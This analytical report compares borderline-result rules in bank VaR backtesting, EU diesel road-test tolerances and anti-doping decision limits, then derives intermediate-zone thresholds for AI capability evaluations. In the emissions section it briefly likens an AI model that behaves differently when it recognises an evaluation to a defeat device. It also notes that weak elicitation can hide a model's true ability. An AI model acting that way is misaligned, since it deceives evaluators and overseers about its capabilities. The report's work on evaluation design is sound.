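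Early evidence from Canada suggested instead that banks overstated their risk. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, extracted daily figures from the annual reports of the six largest Canadian commercial banks. Over 7,354 trading days they found two exceptions, where accurate risk models would have produced 74. They estimated that the banks overstated their VaR by 19% to 79%. Among the reasons they give are that the banks were extremely cautious and that, when adding up their risks, the banks underestimated how far gains in one line of business offset losses in another.

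These findings show that a bank can avoid the yellow zone by being too cautious as well as by being accurate. The only penalty for too few exceptions is the extra capital that an inflated VaR requires. The findings don't refute Lucas's argument about incentives, because it assumes that banks care only about the cost of capital, while real banks may also fear the embarrassment of an exception or a dispute with the supervisor.

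Other evidence suggests that some banks do under-report their risk. *Strategic under reporting of bank risk* argues that discretion over modelling choices gives banks a significant ability to understate their trading risk. Slides on the same research, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng's *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, report an average of 0.62 exceptions a quarter at 15 large global banks between 2002 and 2012. Accurate risk models would average about 0.63, so the banks look almost perfect on this figure alone, but the average could hide overcautious years followed by bad ones. A CFA Institute digest (2018) describes a trade-off between saving capital now and risking a penalty later, and reports that the risk of under-reporting is highest at banks with large trading books.

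Banks could also make the test easier by changing what they counted as profit. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that a large fraction of US and international banks tested their risk models on figures that included fees, commissions and revenue from trading during the day. VaR does not estimate fees, and because fees are nearly always positive, they can offset part of a trading loss, hide an exception and let a faulty model pass. The Committee described this problem in 1996 but only urged banks to develop the ability to run tests that avoided it. Under the current rules, banks must exclude fees and commissions. They must also count exceptions for both actual results and the hypothetical results of leaving the previous day's positions unchanged, and use the higher count.

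### Exceptions in 2008 and relief in 2020

The binomial calculation assumes that an exception on one day does not make another more likely on the next. This assumption fails in a crisis, when large losses follow each other for weeks and risk models based on calmer past data adjust slowly. Large US banks had too few exceptions in the years before the 2008 financial crisis and too many, in clusters, during it.

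Exceptions also became much more frequent in Canada. In a student project covering the crisis, *Evaluating Value at Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks*, Chen and Zheng counted 47 exceptions in 4,340 trading days at the five largest banks. That was close to the expected 43, although results differed between banks, but it was about 40 times the rate that Pérignon and colleagues had found. The banks' earlier overstatement of risk seems to have kept the number of exceptions from rising further.

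The crisis also raised doubts about how informative a count of exceptions is. *Exceptions to the rule*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, concluded that exceptions could not be used to predict which banks would fail or get into distress. That warning is fair, but backtesting only checks one estimate, the loss that a bank should exceed on 1% of days, and not whether the bank will survive. A bank can get that estimate right and still face ruinous losses on those days. In 2009 the Committee added a capital requirement that assumed stressed markets. Its later reforms replaced VaR in the capital calculation with expected shortfall, the average of the worst losses, but the backtest still uses VaR.

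Supervisors also found the strongest penalty hard to use. The Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) explains that a bank whose risk model performed poorly was supposed to move to the standardised approach, a formula written by regulators. For a bank with a large trading business, this could raise capital requirements so much that supervisors struggled to enforce the move at short notice. A sudden, large penalty can therefore weaken a rule as well as make it harsh, because officials hesitate to impose it.

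The pandemic caused another cluster of exceptions in March 2020. On 30 March, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority let banks offset the resulting increases in their multipliers by temporarily reducing another part of their capital requirement. In June, the EU amended its capital rules so that supervisors could disregard exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from faults in a bank's risk model. The Basel Committee also postponed its revised market-risk rules by a year, to January 2023.

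The relief had a sound statistical basis, because when one shock causes exceptions at dozens of banks, the number of exceptions is weak evidence about any one bank's risk model. An automatic increase would also have required banks to hold more capital just as they were losing money. Yet supervisors had to improvise special measures for a situation anticipated in the 1996 document, and banks may expect similar treatment next time. The current rules allow trading desks to keep using their risk models when exceptional stress affects several banks, provided they adapt the models as quickly as practicable.

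### The current rules and the amber attribution zone

The boundaries of the three bank-wide zones have not changed, and national regulators have copied them closely. For example, *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, in the rulebook of the Saudi Central Bank (SAMA), reproduces the error table and the schedule. The wording on the burden of proof has changed. The version of the Basel Committee's *Application guidance* that took effect in December 2019 presumed an increase unless the bank could show that it was unwarranted. Under the current text, supervisors "will impose" a higher requirement in the amber zone, and the sentence on rebuttal is gone. Supervisors are still advised to encourage the bank to present more information before they act, so some discretion probably remains, but the bank has lost its clearest legal argument.

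Banks must now also pass tests for each trading desk, a group of traders with its own positions. For desk-level backtesting, the Committee went back to a single cutoff. A desk with more than 12 exceptions at 99% confidence, or more than 30 at 97.5%, has to use the standardised approach. The Committee accepted many misses in order to make false alarms very rare. An accurate desk would exceed the 12-exception limit only about twice in a million years of testing, but a desk with only 95% coverage would stay within it about half the time.

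A newer test, the profit-and-loss attribution test, does have an intermediate zone. It compares two versions of a trading desk's daily results, one from the risk model and one from the systems the bank uses to value its trades. If the risk model leaves out important risks, the two versions will diverge. The test uses two measures: a correlation, which shows whether both versions rank the 250 days in a similar order, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of results.

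| Zone | Correlation | Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | and below 0.09 | The desk uses its risk model |
| Amber | Any other combination | Any other combination | The desk uses its risk model but adds a capital surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70 | or above 0.12 | The desk must use the standardised approach |

When the Committee designed this test in 2016, a desk either passed or failed. The Committee proposed the amber zone in its *Revisions to the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2018) because an immediate switch to the standardised approach could make a desk's capital requirement very volatile. The 2019 explanatory note states more explicitly that the change was meant "to reduce potential cliff effects". The Committee therefore justified the amber zone by cliff effects, whereas it had justified the backtesting zones by error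 rates more than twenty years earlier.

As the Committee proposed it in 2018, the surcharge is half the difference between the standardised requirement and the requirement from the risk models, scaled by the importance of the amber desks. If all of a bank's eligible desks were amber, the surcharge would be half the capital increase from moving them to the standardised approach. The capital requirement therefore rises in two smaller steps instead of one large one.

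The attribution test also has a form of hysteresis. A desk enters the red zone when its correlation falls below 0.70. To leave, it must produce green results, which means a correlation above 0.80, and must have met the backtesting limits over the past 12 months.

### What carries over to AI tests

The error table is the most useful part to copy. The Committee published the chance of every outcome for risk models of different quality, so anyone can check its claims, including the doubtful one about the green zone. An AI regulator could do the same for a test with a known number of tasks, and would then have to defend its chosen error rates in public. The Committee's treatment of explanations would also transfer well. A developer whose model scores in the intermediate zone could document each success it considers spurious, such as a task whose answer had leaked, and would have to show that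 the score overstates the model's ability.

The Basel zone edges do not transfer to AI capability thresholds, because they depend on a known target. An accurate 99% VaR has an exception rate of 1% by definition, so the binomial distribution gives the probability of any number of exceptions. The share of hacking tasks at which an AI model becomes dangerous is not fixed by definition, so someone has to choose and justify a level, like the 60% assumed in the 100-task example, before calculating any edges.

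Banks also get a new observation every trading day, so a supervisor who is unsure about a yellow result will know more in three months. Rerunning an AI evaluation on the same tasks adds much less information, and writing good new tasks is slow. AI results may also cluster, as banks' exceptions did in the crises of 2008 and 2020. If tasks that depend on the same skill or software succeed or fail together, 250 of them can carry far less information than 250 independent tasks.

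An even larger difference is that a bank chooses its risk model but its losses depend on the market, so a bank that understates its VaR will usually find out within a year or two. An AI developer produces its own test results. If it puts little effort into testing, its model gets a low score, and the error may go unnoticed until somebody misuses the model. Lucas's worry about weak penalties therefore applies more strongly to AI, because detection is less likely. AI evaluations need a substitute for the market, such as an outside laboratory that runs the evaluation with its own elicitation.

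The Basel zones depend on a supervisor who can demand records, raise the capital requirement and withdraw permission to use a risk model, whereas a company judges its own explanations under its own safety framework. Capital is also easy to adjust in small steps, so a supervisor can raise the requirement by 13% for five exceptions and 17% for six. Some requirements on AI developers can be adjusted in the same way, such as the amount of monitoring or the number of customers with access, but the decision to release a model's weights can't be.

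## What happened when Europe negotiated a tolerance for car emissions tests?

Road tests of diesel cars give less certain readings than laboratory tests. The EU dealt with this by raising its single cutoff rather than creating an intermediate zone like the one for banks. From 2017, a new diesel model could emit up to 2.1 times the legal limit in a road test and still pass. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had first proposed a multiplier of 1.6, but national officials agreed on the higher figure. The multiplier, called a conformity factor, has since fallen to 1.1.

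### Why the tests moved onto the road

A manufacturer can sell a new car model in the EU only after type approval, an official check that a prototype meets safety and environmental rules. The Euro 6 standard, which has applied to new models since September 2014, limits a diesel car's nitrogen oxide emissions to 80 milligrams per kilometre, down from 180 under Euro 5. Until 2017, a car had to meet the limit only in a laboratory test that followed a fixed driving cycle.

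Many diesel cars emitted far more on the road. *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that most diesel cars approved under the old system emitted up to several grams per kilometre. Some of this gap came from cheating. *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek delivered on 10 June 2021* recounts that the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen in September 2015 of breaching American emissions standards. The company then admitted to installing a "defeat device", which turned the emissions controls on when it recognised a laboratory test and off on the road.

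An AI model that behaves differently when it recognises an evaluation creates a similar problem. For cars, the EU responded by making the test more like real driving. The Commission's scientists were studying road tests by 2007, well before the scandal, and in 2011 it set up a working group with the industry and other interested parties to design a procedure. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016) then added a road test to the laboratory test, so that a new car model would have to pass both.

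In the road test, the car carries a portable emissions measurement system. One instrument measures the concentration of nitrogen oxides in the exhaust, and another measures how much exhaust the engine produces. Combining the two over the length of the trip gives nitrogen oxide emissions in milligrams per kilometre, so an error in either instrument affects the result. The instruments can also drift, meaning their response to a gas of known concentration changes over time.

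A car's emissions also vary from trip to trip with traffic, weather and driving style. According to the regulation, a single road test cannot cover the full range of conditions. But if a car emits more in heavy traffic, a higher reading there is correct, so only instrument error is a reason to doubt a reading.

### Two allowances in one number

The 2016 regulation set the highest reading that a car could produce and still pass:

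Highest passing reading = conformity factor × Euro 6 limit

The first regulation's table of factors listed only "tbd" for nitrogen oxides. A few weeks later, a second regulation, 2016/646, set the factor at 2.1 initially and 1.5 after that. For a diesel car, the cutoffs were therefore 80 × 2.1 = 168 mg/km and 80 × 1.5 = 120 mg/km. The first cutoff was only 12 mg/km below the old Euro 5 limit.

The regulation wrote the factor of 1.5 as 1 plus a margin of 0.5, and defined the margin as the additional measurement uncertainty that portable equipment introduces. It also required that the margin be reviewed every year and revised as the equipment improved.

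The temporary factor of 2.1, which applied at the manufacturer's request, allowed for more than instrument error. Its cutoff of 168 mg/km consists of the legal limit of 80, 40 for instrument error and 48 that the definition of the margin does not cover. The Commission said it phased in the road test to let manufacturers adapt gradually, which explains the extra 48 much better than measurement error does. The Joint Research Centre nevertheless describes the whole temporary factor as reflecting statistical uncertainty in the procedure and the equipment. That is hard to accept, because measurement uncertainty does not depend on whether a manufacturer requests the higher factor.

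### What the Commission proposed and what governments agreed

The Commission's first proposal gives some idea of how much of the final tolerance had a technical basis. *EU court rejects “excessively high” RDE NOx limits* (2018), from the engine emissions website DieselNet, reports that the Commission's working document had factors of 1.6 and 1.2. In October 2015, the committee of national officials that votes on such rules agreed on 2.1 and 1.5 instead.

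| Step | Commission's proposal | Cutoff | Agreed factor | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 1.6 | 128 mg/km | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| Final | 1.2 | 96 mg/km | 1.5 | 120 mg/km |

If the proposed 1.2 also meant 1 plus a margin for instrument error, the negotiators raised that margin from 20% of the limit to 50%, even though the instruments were the same before and after the vote. Experience with road tests was limited, so some disagreement about the instruments' accuracy would be understandable, but such a large increase looks more like the result of bargaining than of a new estimate.

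Manufacturers had a reasonable case for more time. To pass the road test, they had to improve the catalytic systems that remove nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust, and fit them to models that had none. Germany later warned that suddenly losing the factors could halt the production, approval and registration of new cars. The manufacturers' association also argued that some coefficient was needed to compare road results with laboratory results.

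The critics rejected both the size of the factors and the technical explanation for them. A European Parliament inquiry, which Bobek quotes, called the conformity factor "not justifiable from a technical perspective" and a de facto blanket exemption from the limits. Tatì (2020), in *Cities' Legal Actions in the EU*, concludes that the committee procedure failed to prevent regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over the rules it must follow.

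The need for time can justify the temporary part of the factor if the regulator presents it as a concession and gives it an end date. The larger final margin was supposed to reflect the accuracy of a measuring device, so the need for time cannot justify it.

### A higher cutoff without an intermediate zone

A conformity factor keeps a single cutoff but moves it in favour of the party under test. A factor of 1.5 raises the cutoff from 80 to 120 mg/km. A car measured at 119 mg/km then passes just as fully as one measured at 20, and a car measured at 121 fails.

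If readings follow a normal distribution around a car's true emissions, with a standard deviation of 25% of the true value, then a reading of 120 mg/km from a car that emits exactly 80 mg/km would be two standard deviations too high.

| True emissions | Chance of passing with a cutoff of 80 | Chance of passing with a cutoff of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 mg/km | 91% | Over 99% |
| 80 mg/km | 50% | 98% |
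| 100 mg/km | 21% | 79% |
| 120 mg/km | 9% | 50% |
| 150 mg/km | 3% | 21% |

The conformity factor almost eliminates false alarms, as manufacturers wanted, but a car that emits 25% more than the law allows passes about four times in five. With an intermediate zone from 80 to 120, a car with a reading in that range would instead be sent for another trip or a closer inspection. A doubtful result in the Basel yellow zone originally put the burden of proof on the bank, whereas a conformity factor gives the manufacturer the benefit of the doubt without requiring any explanation.

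The road-test rules had provisions for some doubtful results. An approval authority could declare a test void if the data were poor. Early on, if a trip met the requirements of only one of the two methods for evaluating the data, the tester had to repeat the trip. A pass created only a presumption that the car complied, which later tests could overturn. But a reading close to the limit did not trigger any of these provisions.

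An AI regulator could make the same choice without noticing. In the earlier example of a 100-task test with a cutoff at 60, a tolerance of ten tasks in the developer's favour would raise the cutoff to 70. A model with a true success rate of 60% would then trigger the duties only about 2% of the time, and the chance of missing a model with a true rate of 65% would rise from 13% to about 83%. (A guard band can move the cutoff in the other direction, so that duties begin before a score reaches the danger level.)

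### Paris, Brussels and Madrid go to court

The three cities, which had restricted traffic to reduce air pollution, challenged the factors in 2016. They argued that the Commission had no right to relax limits set by the European Parliament and the Council, the EU's legislature. The 2007 law that contains the Euro 6 limits lets the Commission decide how to test cars but allows it to change only "non-essential" elements of the law.

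In December 2018, the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, ruled for the cities. It reasoned that the limits on nitrogen oxides are an essential element of the law and that cars must meet them in real driving, so the Commission had no power to change them for road tests by applying coefficients (General Court of the European Union, *Press Release No 198/18*, 2018).

The Commission replied that it had not changed the limit and that the factor only corrected for uncertainty. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in *Ville de Paris κατά Επιτροπής*. The judges considered it acceptable for a rule to correct the measurement for instrument error and leave the limit alone, if the margin of error was narrow enough. But they said that multiplying the limit to account for that error necessarily changes the standard.

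The judges added that the factors would have been too high even if the Commission had had the power to set them. A margin of 50% on the limit of 80 mg/km allows a reading of 120, which assumes that the true figure could be 33% lower than the reading. With that much uncertainty, they found, a road test could not show whether a car met the limit or even came close to it. If the instrument can err equally in both directions, their point is stronger, because a reading of 120 could also come from a car that emits 160.

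The court annulled only the provision that contained the factors, and let it remain in force for up to 12 months after the deadline for appeals passed or, if there was an appeal, after its dismissal. The Commission, Germany and Hungary appealed.

The best argument from the tolerance's defenders was that the road test had made the rules stricter. A car still had to meet 80 mg/km in the laboratory and now had to pass a second test, so adding that test could not have weakened the first. DieselNet similarly argues that 168 mg/km on the road was a much harder target than 80 mg/km in the old laboratory test, because emissions depend on how a car is driven. On this view, press reports such as Holder's *EU ordered to strengthen car emissions tests in 'landmark' court ruling* were misleading when they said the rule let carmakers exceed the limits by up to 110%. They would have been comparing results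 from two different tests, like comparing AI scores from different harnesses.

Bobek, then an Advocate General at the EU's highest court, accepted that the road test had probably improved matters in practice. But he compared the new rule with what the law already required, which was that cars meet the limit in normal use, rather than with what manufacturers had been getting away with. The Commission had expressly tolerated emissions above that limit. Bobek found no fault in principle with the idea that an excessively lenient test can change a limit without anyone amending the text, and he advised the court to dismiss the appeals.

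His legal argument that the tolerance was weaker than the existing law is convincing, but the Commission and DieselNet are right that it improved on existing practice.

On 13 January 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union set aside the 2018 judgment and dismissed the cities' actions as inadmissible, without ruling on the merits (*Press Release No 2/22*, 2022, on case C-177/19 P and two related cases). A city can challenge an EU regulation only if the regulation is of "direct concern" to it. The General Court had thought that EU law prevented cities from restricting the use of approved cars on the basis of their emissions. The Court of Justice held that the relevant directive governs the sale of new cars and leaves cities free to restrict local traffic, so the factors did not directly affect the cities' legal position.

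The annulment therefore never took effect, and the factors stayed in force throughout the dispute. The court did not rule on their size or on the Commission's power to set them, so the outcome is not an endorsement of the factors. The case shows how hard it can be for outsiders to challenge a negotiated tolerance. Bobek had warned that narrow rules on who may sue could leave the industry as perhaps the only group able to challenge a rule it had helped to negotiate. Regulators would then have more reason to satisfy the industry than people exposed to the exhaust.

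### How the margin shrank

While the case was in the courts, reviews of the equipment brought the factor down. When the second step began in 2020, the factor for new models was 1.43 instead of the planned 1.5. It fell to 1.1 in September 2023, under the Euro 6e version of the standard.

| Factor | Cutoff for a diesel car | Part of a reading at the cutoff that the rule treats as possible error or concession |
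|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 168 mg/km | 52% |
| 1.5 (planned) | 120 mg/km | 33% |
| 1.43 | 114 mg/km | 30% |
| 1.1 | 88 mg/km | 9% |

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023) attributes the latest reduction to two reviews of the portable equipment that the Joint Research Centre published in 2020 and 2021. The regulation also changed how testers calculate road test results, so better knowledge of the instruments may not account for the whole fall from 0.43 to 0.10.

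The 2023 regulation also changed the form of the rule. In 2016, a road test result had to stay below a multiple of the emission limit. Now the final result, after the prescribed calculation, must not exceed the limit itself. This is close to the method that the General Court had considered acceptable. The two forms can be equivalent, since dividing a reading of 88 by 1.1 has the same effect as multiplying the limit of 80 by 1.1. But correcting the reading keeps the legal limit at 80 for everybody and presents the allowance as a claim about the measuring instrument's accuracy, which other laboratories can check.

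A smaller margin makes the road test far more useful if it reflects a real fall in measurement error. Suppose the standard deviation of the readings fell from 25% of a car's true emissions to 5%, and the factor from 1.5 to 1.1. A car that emits exactly 80 mg/km would still pass about 98% of the time, but a car that emits 100 mg/km would pass less than 1% of the time, down from 79%.

The EU adopted Euro 7 in 2024 as the successor to Euro 6 and kept the limit for diesel cars at 80 mg/km. Regulators could therefore tighten the road test for these cars further only by changing the margin or the test conditions.

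### Does a tolerance become the new limit?

Critics of tolerances argue that manufacturers will design their products to the highest reading that passes, making that reading the real limit. Manufacturers have an incentive to do this whenever cleaner exhaust costs money, and the incentive is strongest when the tolerance is much larger than the measurement error. If the standard deviation were only 5% but the factor stayed at 1.5, a manufacturer could build a car that emits 110 mg/km, well over the legal limit, and expect it to pass about 97% of the time.

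Measurements of later cars support at most part of the objection. Since 2015, the Joint Research Centre has tested 117 cars on the road, chosen by technology, sales and manufacturer. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the road-test rules met their on-road limits. Diesel cars improved the most, with emissions falling from as much as several grams per kilometre to no more than 168 milligrams. Even starting from one gram, that is a cut of at least 83%.

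But those limits include the conformity factor, so a diesel car approved under the factor of 2.1 counts as compliant whether it emits 30 or 160 mg/km. Full compliance shows that manufacturers took the higher cutoff seriously. To tell whether they also aimed for the legal limit of 80 mg/km, we would need to know how many of the cars had readings between the two. The tests also covered only the temperatures, altitudes and driving styles that the regulation prescribes.

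The objection is weaker as a prediction that a tolerance, once granted, will never go away. The cutoff for new diesel models fell from 168 to 88 mg/km in six years, and cars approved under the factor of 1.43 met the lower limit in the Joint Research Centre's tests. The temporary concession had an end date from the start. The remaining margin was defined to cover only instrument error, and a public scientific body published its reviews of that error, so a margin of 0.5 became hard to defend once the evidence supported a smaller one. The 2018 judgment may also have added pressure.

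The reductions were still slow. The regulation called for annual reviews, but the margin did not reach 0.10 until 2023, and cars approved under the earlier factors will stay on the road for many years. An AI regulator that granted a generous tolerance could face a worse version of this problem if developers released model weights before the tolerance was reduced, because reducing it later would not recall the weights.

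A tolerance for AI evaluations would also be harder to tie to measurement error. A technician can check a portable analyser against a gas of known concentration, but no AI model has a known true level of ability to check a test against. Without that reference, nobody can measure how far weak elicitation has lowered a score, so a developer could argue for a large margin with little risk of contradiction. The part of the margin that covers chance could still shrink on a schedule as testers add tasks.

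## Where should the edges of the intermediate zone lie, and do they remove the cliff?

On a 100-task test, an intermediate zone from 57 to 62 successes works reasonably well if a true success rate of 50% is acceptable and one of 65% is dangerous. Fewer than 4% of dangerous models score below the zone and get no duties, and fewer than 1% of acceptable models score above it and get the full duties at once. About a quarter of dangerous models and one in eleven acceptable models fall inside the zone and are left unclassified. Whether the zone also removes the cliff depends on which duties apply inside it. If almost none or almost all of them do, the large jump in duties just moves to one edge of the zone.

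### Guard bands and who bears the doubt

Europe's conformity factor for cars is a type of guard band, a tool common in laboratories. A guard band is a margin between a legal limit and the reading at which somebody acts, and that reading can be above or below the limit. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (the science of measurement) wrote the standard guide to such decisions, JCGM (2012).

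The simplest rule in the guide has no guard band. A reading inside the limit passes and a reading outside it fails, so the tester and the party under test share the risk of a mistake. If the reading is very close to the limit, the decision can have up to a 50% chance of being wrong.

Under guarded acceptance, an item passes only if its reading is inside the limit by a set margin. The margin is often twice the standard uncertainty, the standard deviation that describes doubt about the true value. With that margin and normally distributed errors, an item that only just passes has a 2.3% chance of breaking the limit. Uncertainty counts against the party under test, because a borderline item fails even if its true value is within the limit.

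Guarded rejection puts the margin on the other side, so that an authority acts only when it has clear evidence of a breach. In JCGM's example, a radar gun has an uncertainty of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h, so police who want to be 99.9% sure of a breach should start writing tickets at about 107 km/h. A driver measured at 104 km/h would get no ticket, and other road users would bear the risk that the driver was speeding. The conformity factor worked the same way, although its early values allowed for much more than instrument error.

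Proposals for AI tend towards guarded acceptance. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), a memo from an Oxford workshop, recommends safety buffers that keep borderline systems out of the lower tiers, sized to the likely measurement error. An early example protocol from ARC Evals (now METR) is more specific. To show that a model is below a threshold, a developer calculates a 95% confidence interval for its score. If the interval includes the threshold, the developer must either run more tests or treat the model as above the threshold. On the 100-task test, with the danger level at 65%, only scores of 55 or lower would pass.

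An intermediate zone combines the two kinds of guard band. A score below the zone is good evidence that the model is acceptable, and a score above it is good evidence that the model is dangerous. A score within the zone supports neither conclusion.

### Decision limits in anti-doping

Drug testing in sport has used guard bands of this kind for years. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) prohibits most substances on its list in any amount, but a few have a permitted level, often because athletes use them as ordinary medicines. *The regulation of threshold levels for prohibited substances* (Duffy, Henderson and O'Brien, 2023) counts eight such substances in the 2022 rules, and German Sport University Cologne's *Decision limits for doping substances* still listed them for 2026.

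For each one, WADA sets a threshold and a higher decision limit. A laboratory reports a violation only above the decision limit, which is:

Decision limit = threshold + 1.645 × the largest measurement uncertainty that WADA allows

The factor 1.645 comes from the normal distribution and makes the laboratory at least 95% confident that the true concentration exceeds the threshold. WADA then rounds the result up to two significant figures. The table compares the calculated values with some limits from WADA (2020).

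| Substance | Threshold | Largest allowed uncertainty | Threshold plus guard band | Decision limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salbutamol (asthma) | 1.00 µg/ml | 10% | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Formoterol (asthma) | 40.0 ng/ml | 15% | 49.9 | 50.0 |
| Ephedrine | 10.0 µg/ml | 5% | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| Pseudoephedrine | 150 µg/ml | 5% | 162 | 170 |
| Morphine | 1.00 µg/ml | 15% | 1.25 | 1.30 |

The allowed uncertainty usually comes from exercises in which many laboratories measure the same samples, so it reflects differences between laboratories as well as the scatter within one. A very precise laboratory doesn't get a lower decision limit. In one of WADA's examples, a laboratory measures ephedrine with an uncertainty of 3.6%. With that precision, it could be 95% confident of a breach at about 10.6 µg/ml, but it must still report 10.8 µg/ml as negative. WADA gives up some accuracy, but an athlete's result depends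 less on which laboratory received the sample.

AI evaluators could copy this part of the system by having several laboratories test the same models and using the spread of their scores to set one guard band for everybody.

WADA also uses readings between the threshold and the decision limit. The laboratory reports them as negative but recommends that the anti-doping authority consider them when planning targeted tests. In a morphine example from WADA (2019), the urine sample was concentrated, so the rules raised the threshold to 1.2 µg/ml and the decision limit to 1.5 µg/ml. The laboratory measured 1.47 µg/ml, which it had to round down to 1.4. That result was not a violation, but it gave the authority a reason to test the athlete again.

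### Deriving the edges for 100 tasks

The same method gives a very wide zone on a small AI test. Suppose the danger level is a true success rate of 60%, and a model exactly at that level should have at most a 5% chance of scoring below the zone and at most a 5% chance of scoring above it. The zone then runs from 52 to 68 successes out of 100. A model with a true rate of 50% would have a 38% chance of landing in the zone, although most people would want to leave that model alone if the danger level is 60%.

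A narrower zone is possible if the regulator names two rates instead of one, an acceptable rate and a dangerous rate, and limits the errors only for models at or beyond them. Take 50% as acceptable and 65% as dangerous. Allow at most 5% of dangerous models in the lowest zone and at most 1% of acceptable models in the highest. If *X* is the number of successes and *p* the true success rate, the lowest zone ends at the largest score *a*, and the highest zone begins at the smallest score *b*, for which:

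P(X ≤ a, if p = 0.65) ≤ 0.05

P(X ≥ b, if p = 0.50) ≤ 0.01

The intermediate zone runs from 57 to 62. A dangerous model scores 56 or less 3.9% of the time and 57 or less 5.9% of the time, so the lowest zone has to end at 56. An acceptable model scores 62 or more 1.05% of the time, just over the allowance, and 63 or more 0.6% of the time, so the highest zone begins at 63.

| True success rate | Lowest zone (0 to 56) | Middle zone (57 to 62) | Highest zone (63 or more) |
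|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (acceptable) | 90.3% | 9.1% | 0.6% |
| 55% | 61.7% | 31.8% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 23.7% | 45.7% | 30.7% |
| 65% (dangerous) | 3.9% | 25.9% | 70.2% |
| 70% | 0.2% | 5.1% | 94.7% |

A single cutoff cannot meet both limits with this test. A cutoff at 57 misses only 3.9% of dangerous models but produces 9.7% false alarms, while a cutoff at 63 cuts false alarms to 0.6% but misses 29.8% of dangerous models. The zone achieves both the 3.9% miss rate and the 0.6% false alarm rate, but only by postponing a decision on every model that scores between 57 and 63. As with the Basel Committee's zones for banks, adding a zone does not make the test better at distinguishing dangerous models from safe ones.

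A single cutoff at 58 is a serious alternative to a zone, with 6.7% false alarms and 5.9% misses. A regulator who can accept both has little statistical reason to add a zone. The zone is worth having if closer scrutiny can reveal which of the models in the middle are dangerous, and if the burden of that scrutiny is much smaller than the harm from a wrong decision.

The error limits don't apply to models between the two reference rates. With the narrower zone, a model with a true rate of 60% lands in the lowest zone almost a quarter of the time. That is tolerable if such a model is only slightly worrying. If it is nearly as dangerous as one at 65%, the regulator should lower the reference rate it treats as dangerous and accept a wider zone.

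### When one mistake is worse than the other

The limits of 5% for dangerous models in the lowest zone and 1% for acceptable models in the highest imply that an unnecessary full duty is the worse mistake. For a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, most regulators would probably want the reverse. Swapping the limits moves the middle zone down to 54 to 58. It then holds 20% of acceptable models and 8% of dangerous ones, and 91% of dangerous models fall in the highest zone.

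Anti-doping authorities instead give priority to avoiding false alarms, which can ruin a career. For one growth hormone test, they set the decision limits to give one false positive in 10,000, according to *Statistical methodology for age-adjustment of the GH-2000 score detecting growth hormone misuse*. The same standard on the 100-task test would start the highest zone at 69 successes. A model with a true success rate of 65% would then reach that zone only 23% of the time.

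Caputo and colleagues recommend larger safety buffers in higher tiers, where missing a dangerous model does more harm. That makes sense, but on a short test, larger buffers quickly increase the share of acceptable models that score above the lowest zone. To let through only one dangerous model in a thousand, that zone would have to end at 49 successes, and 54% of acceptable models would then score above it. A regulator who wants that much caution needs a longer test as well as a larger buffer.

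Costs can also set the edges directly. Let *q* be the probability, given the score, that a model is dangerous. Let a miss cost *M*, a false alarm *F*, and a round of scrutiny *s*, and assume that scrutiny settles the question. Imposing no duties has an expected cost of *qM*, and imposing full duties has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*F*. Scrutiny is the cheapest choice when *s* is less than both, which is when:

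s/M < q < 1 − s/F

If a miss carries a loss of 100, a false alarm 10 and scrutiny 1, a model should go to the middle zone when its probability of being dangerous is between 1% and 90%. If safe models have a true rate of 50%, dangerous models have a true rate of 65%, and both are equally common, the zone covers scores from 51 to 61. If only one model in ten is dangerous, the same score implies a lower probability of danger, so the zone moves up to 54 to 64.

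The width of the zone depends as much on the burden of scrutiny as on the harm from mistakes. If the burden is 5 units instead of 1 and the two kinds of model are equally common, the zone shrinks to the range 53 to 57, and above about 9 units it disappears. A wide zone can be justified when scrutiny means repeating a quick automated test, but only a narrow one when it means a laboratory trial that takes months, like the study of novices in biology.

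It is hard to estimate how bad a miss or a false alarm would be, and anyone who prefers a particular zone can find numbers that produce it. The formula is still useful because a regulator who uses it must state how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, whereas a regulator can choose 5% or 1% without saying so.

### More tasks, and tasks that succeed or fail together

With 200 independent tasks, a single cutoff at 117 successes gives about 1.0% false alarms and 2.4% misses, which meets both of the original limits without any zone. The zone from 57 to 62 is therefore a consequence of the small test. If new tasks are cheap, a longer test may be better than a complicated rule for handling the results of a short one. (A model with a true rate of 58% would still have nearly even odds of landing on either side of 117.)

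But 200 tasks are often worth fewer than 200. If several tasks depend on the same skill, the same software or the same piece of knowledge, a model will tend to solve all of them or none. For tasks in groups of *m*, with a correlation *ρ* between the results within a group, a standard formula gives the number of independent tasks that would carry the same information:

Effective number of tasks = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

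For example, 100 tasks in 20 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.25 within each group, give only as much information as 50 independent tasks. The same is true of 100 tasks in 50 pairs where both tasks always succeed or fail together, and the zone probabilities for these pairs are easy to calculate exactly.

| | 100 independent tasks | 50 pairs, same edges | 50 pairs, new edges |
|---|---|---|---|
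| Middle zone | 57 to 62 | 57 to 62 | 54 to 66 |
| Dangerous models in the lowest zone | 3.9% | 11.9% | 4.0% |
| Acceptable models in the highest zone | 0.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Acceptable models in the middle | 9.1% | 12.9% | 32.8% |
| Dangerous models in the middle | 25.9% | 26.0% | 57.2% |

A regulator who ignored the pairing would let through three times as many dangerous models as intended. Correcting the zone's edges restores the error limits, but more than half of dangerous models then fall in the intermediate zone, and the test classifies far fewer models. A 200-task test of such pairs would need the same zone as a test of 100 independent tasks.

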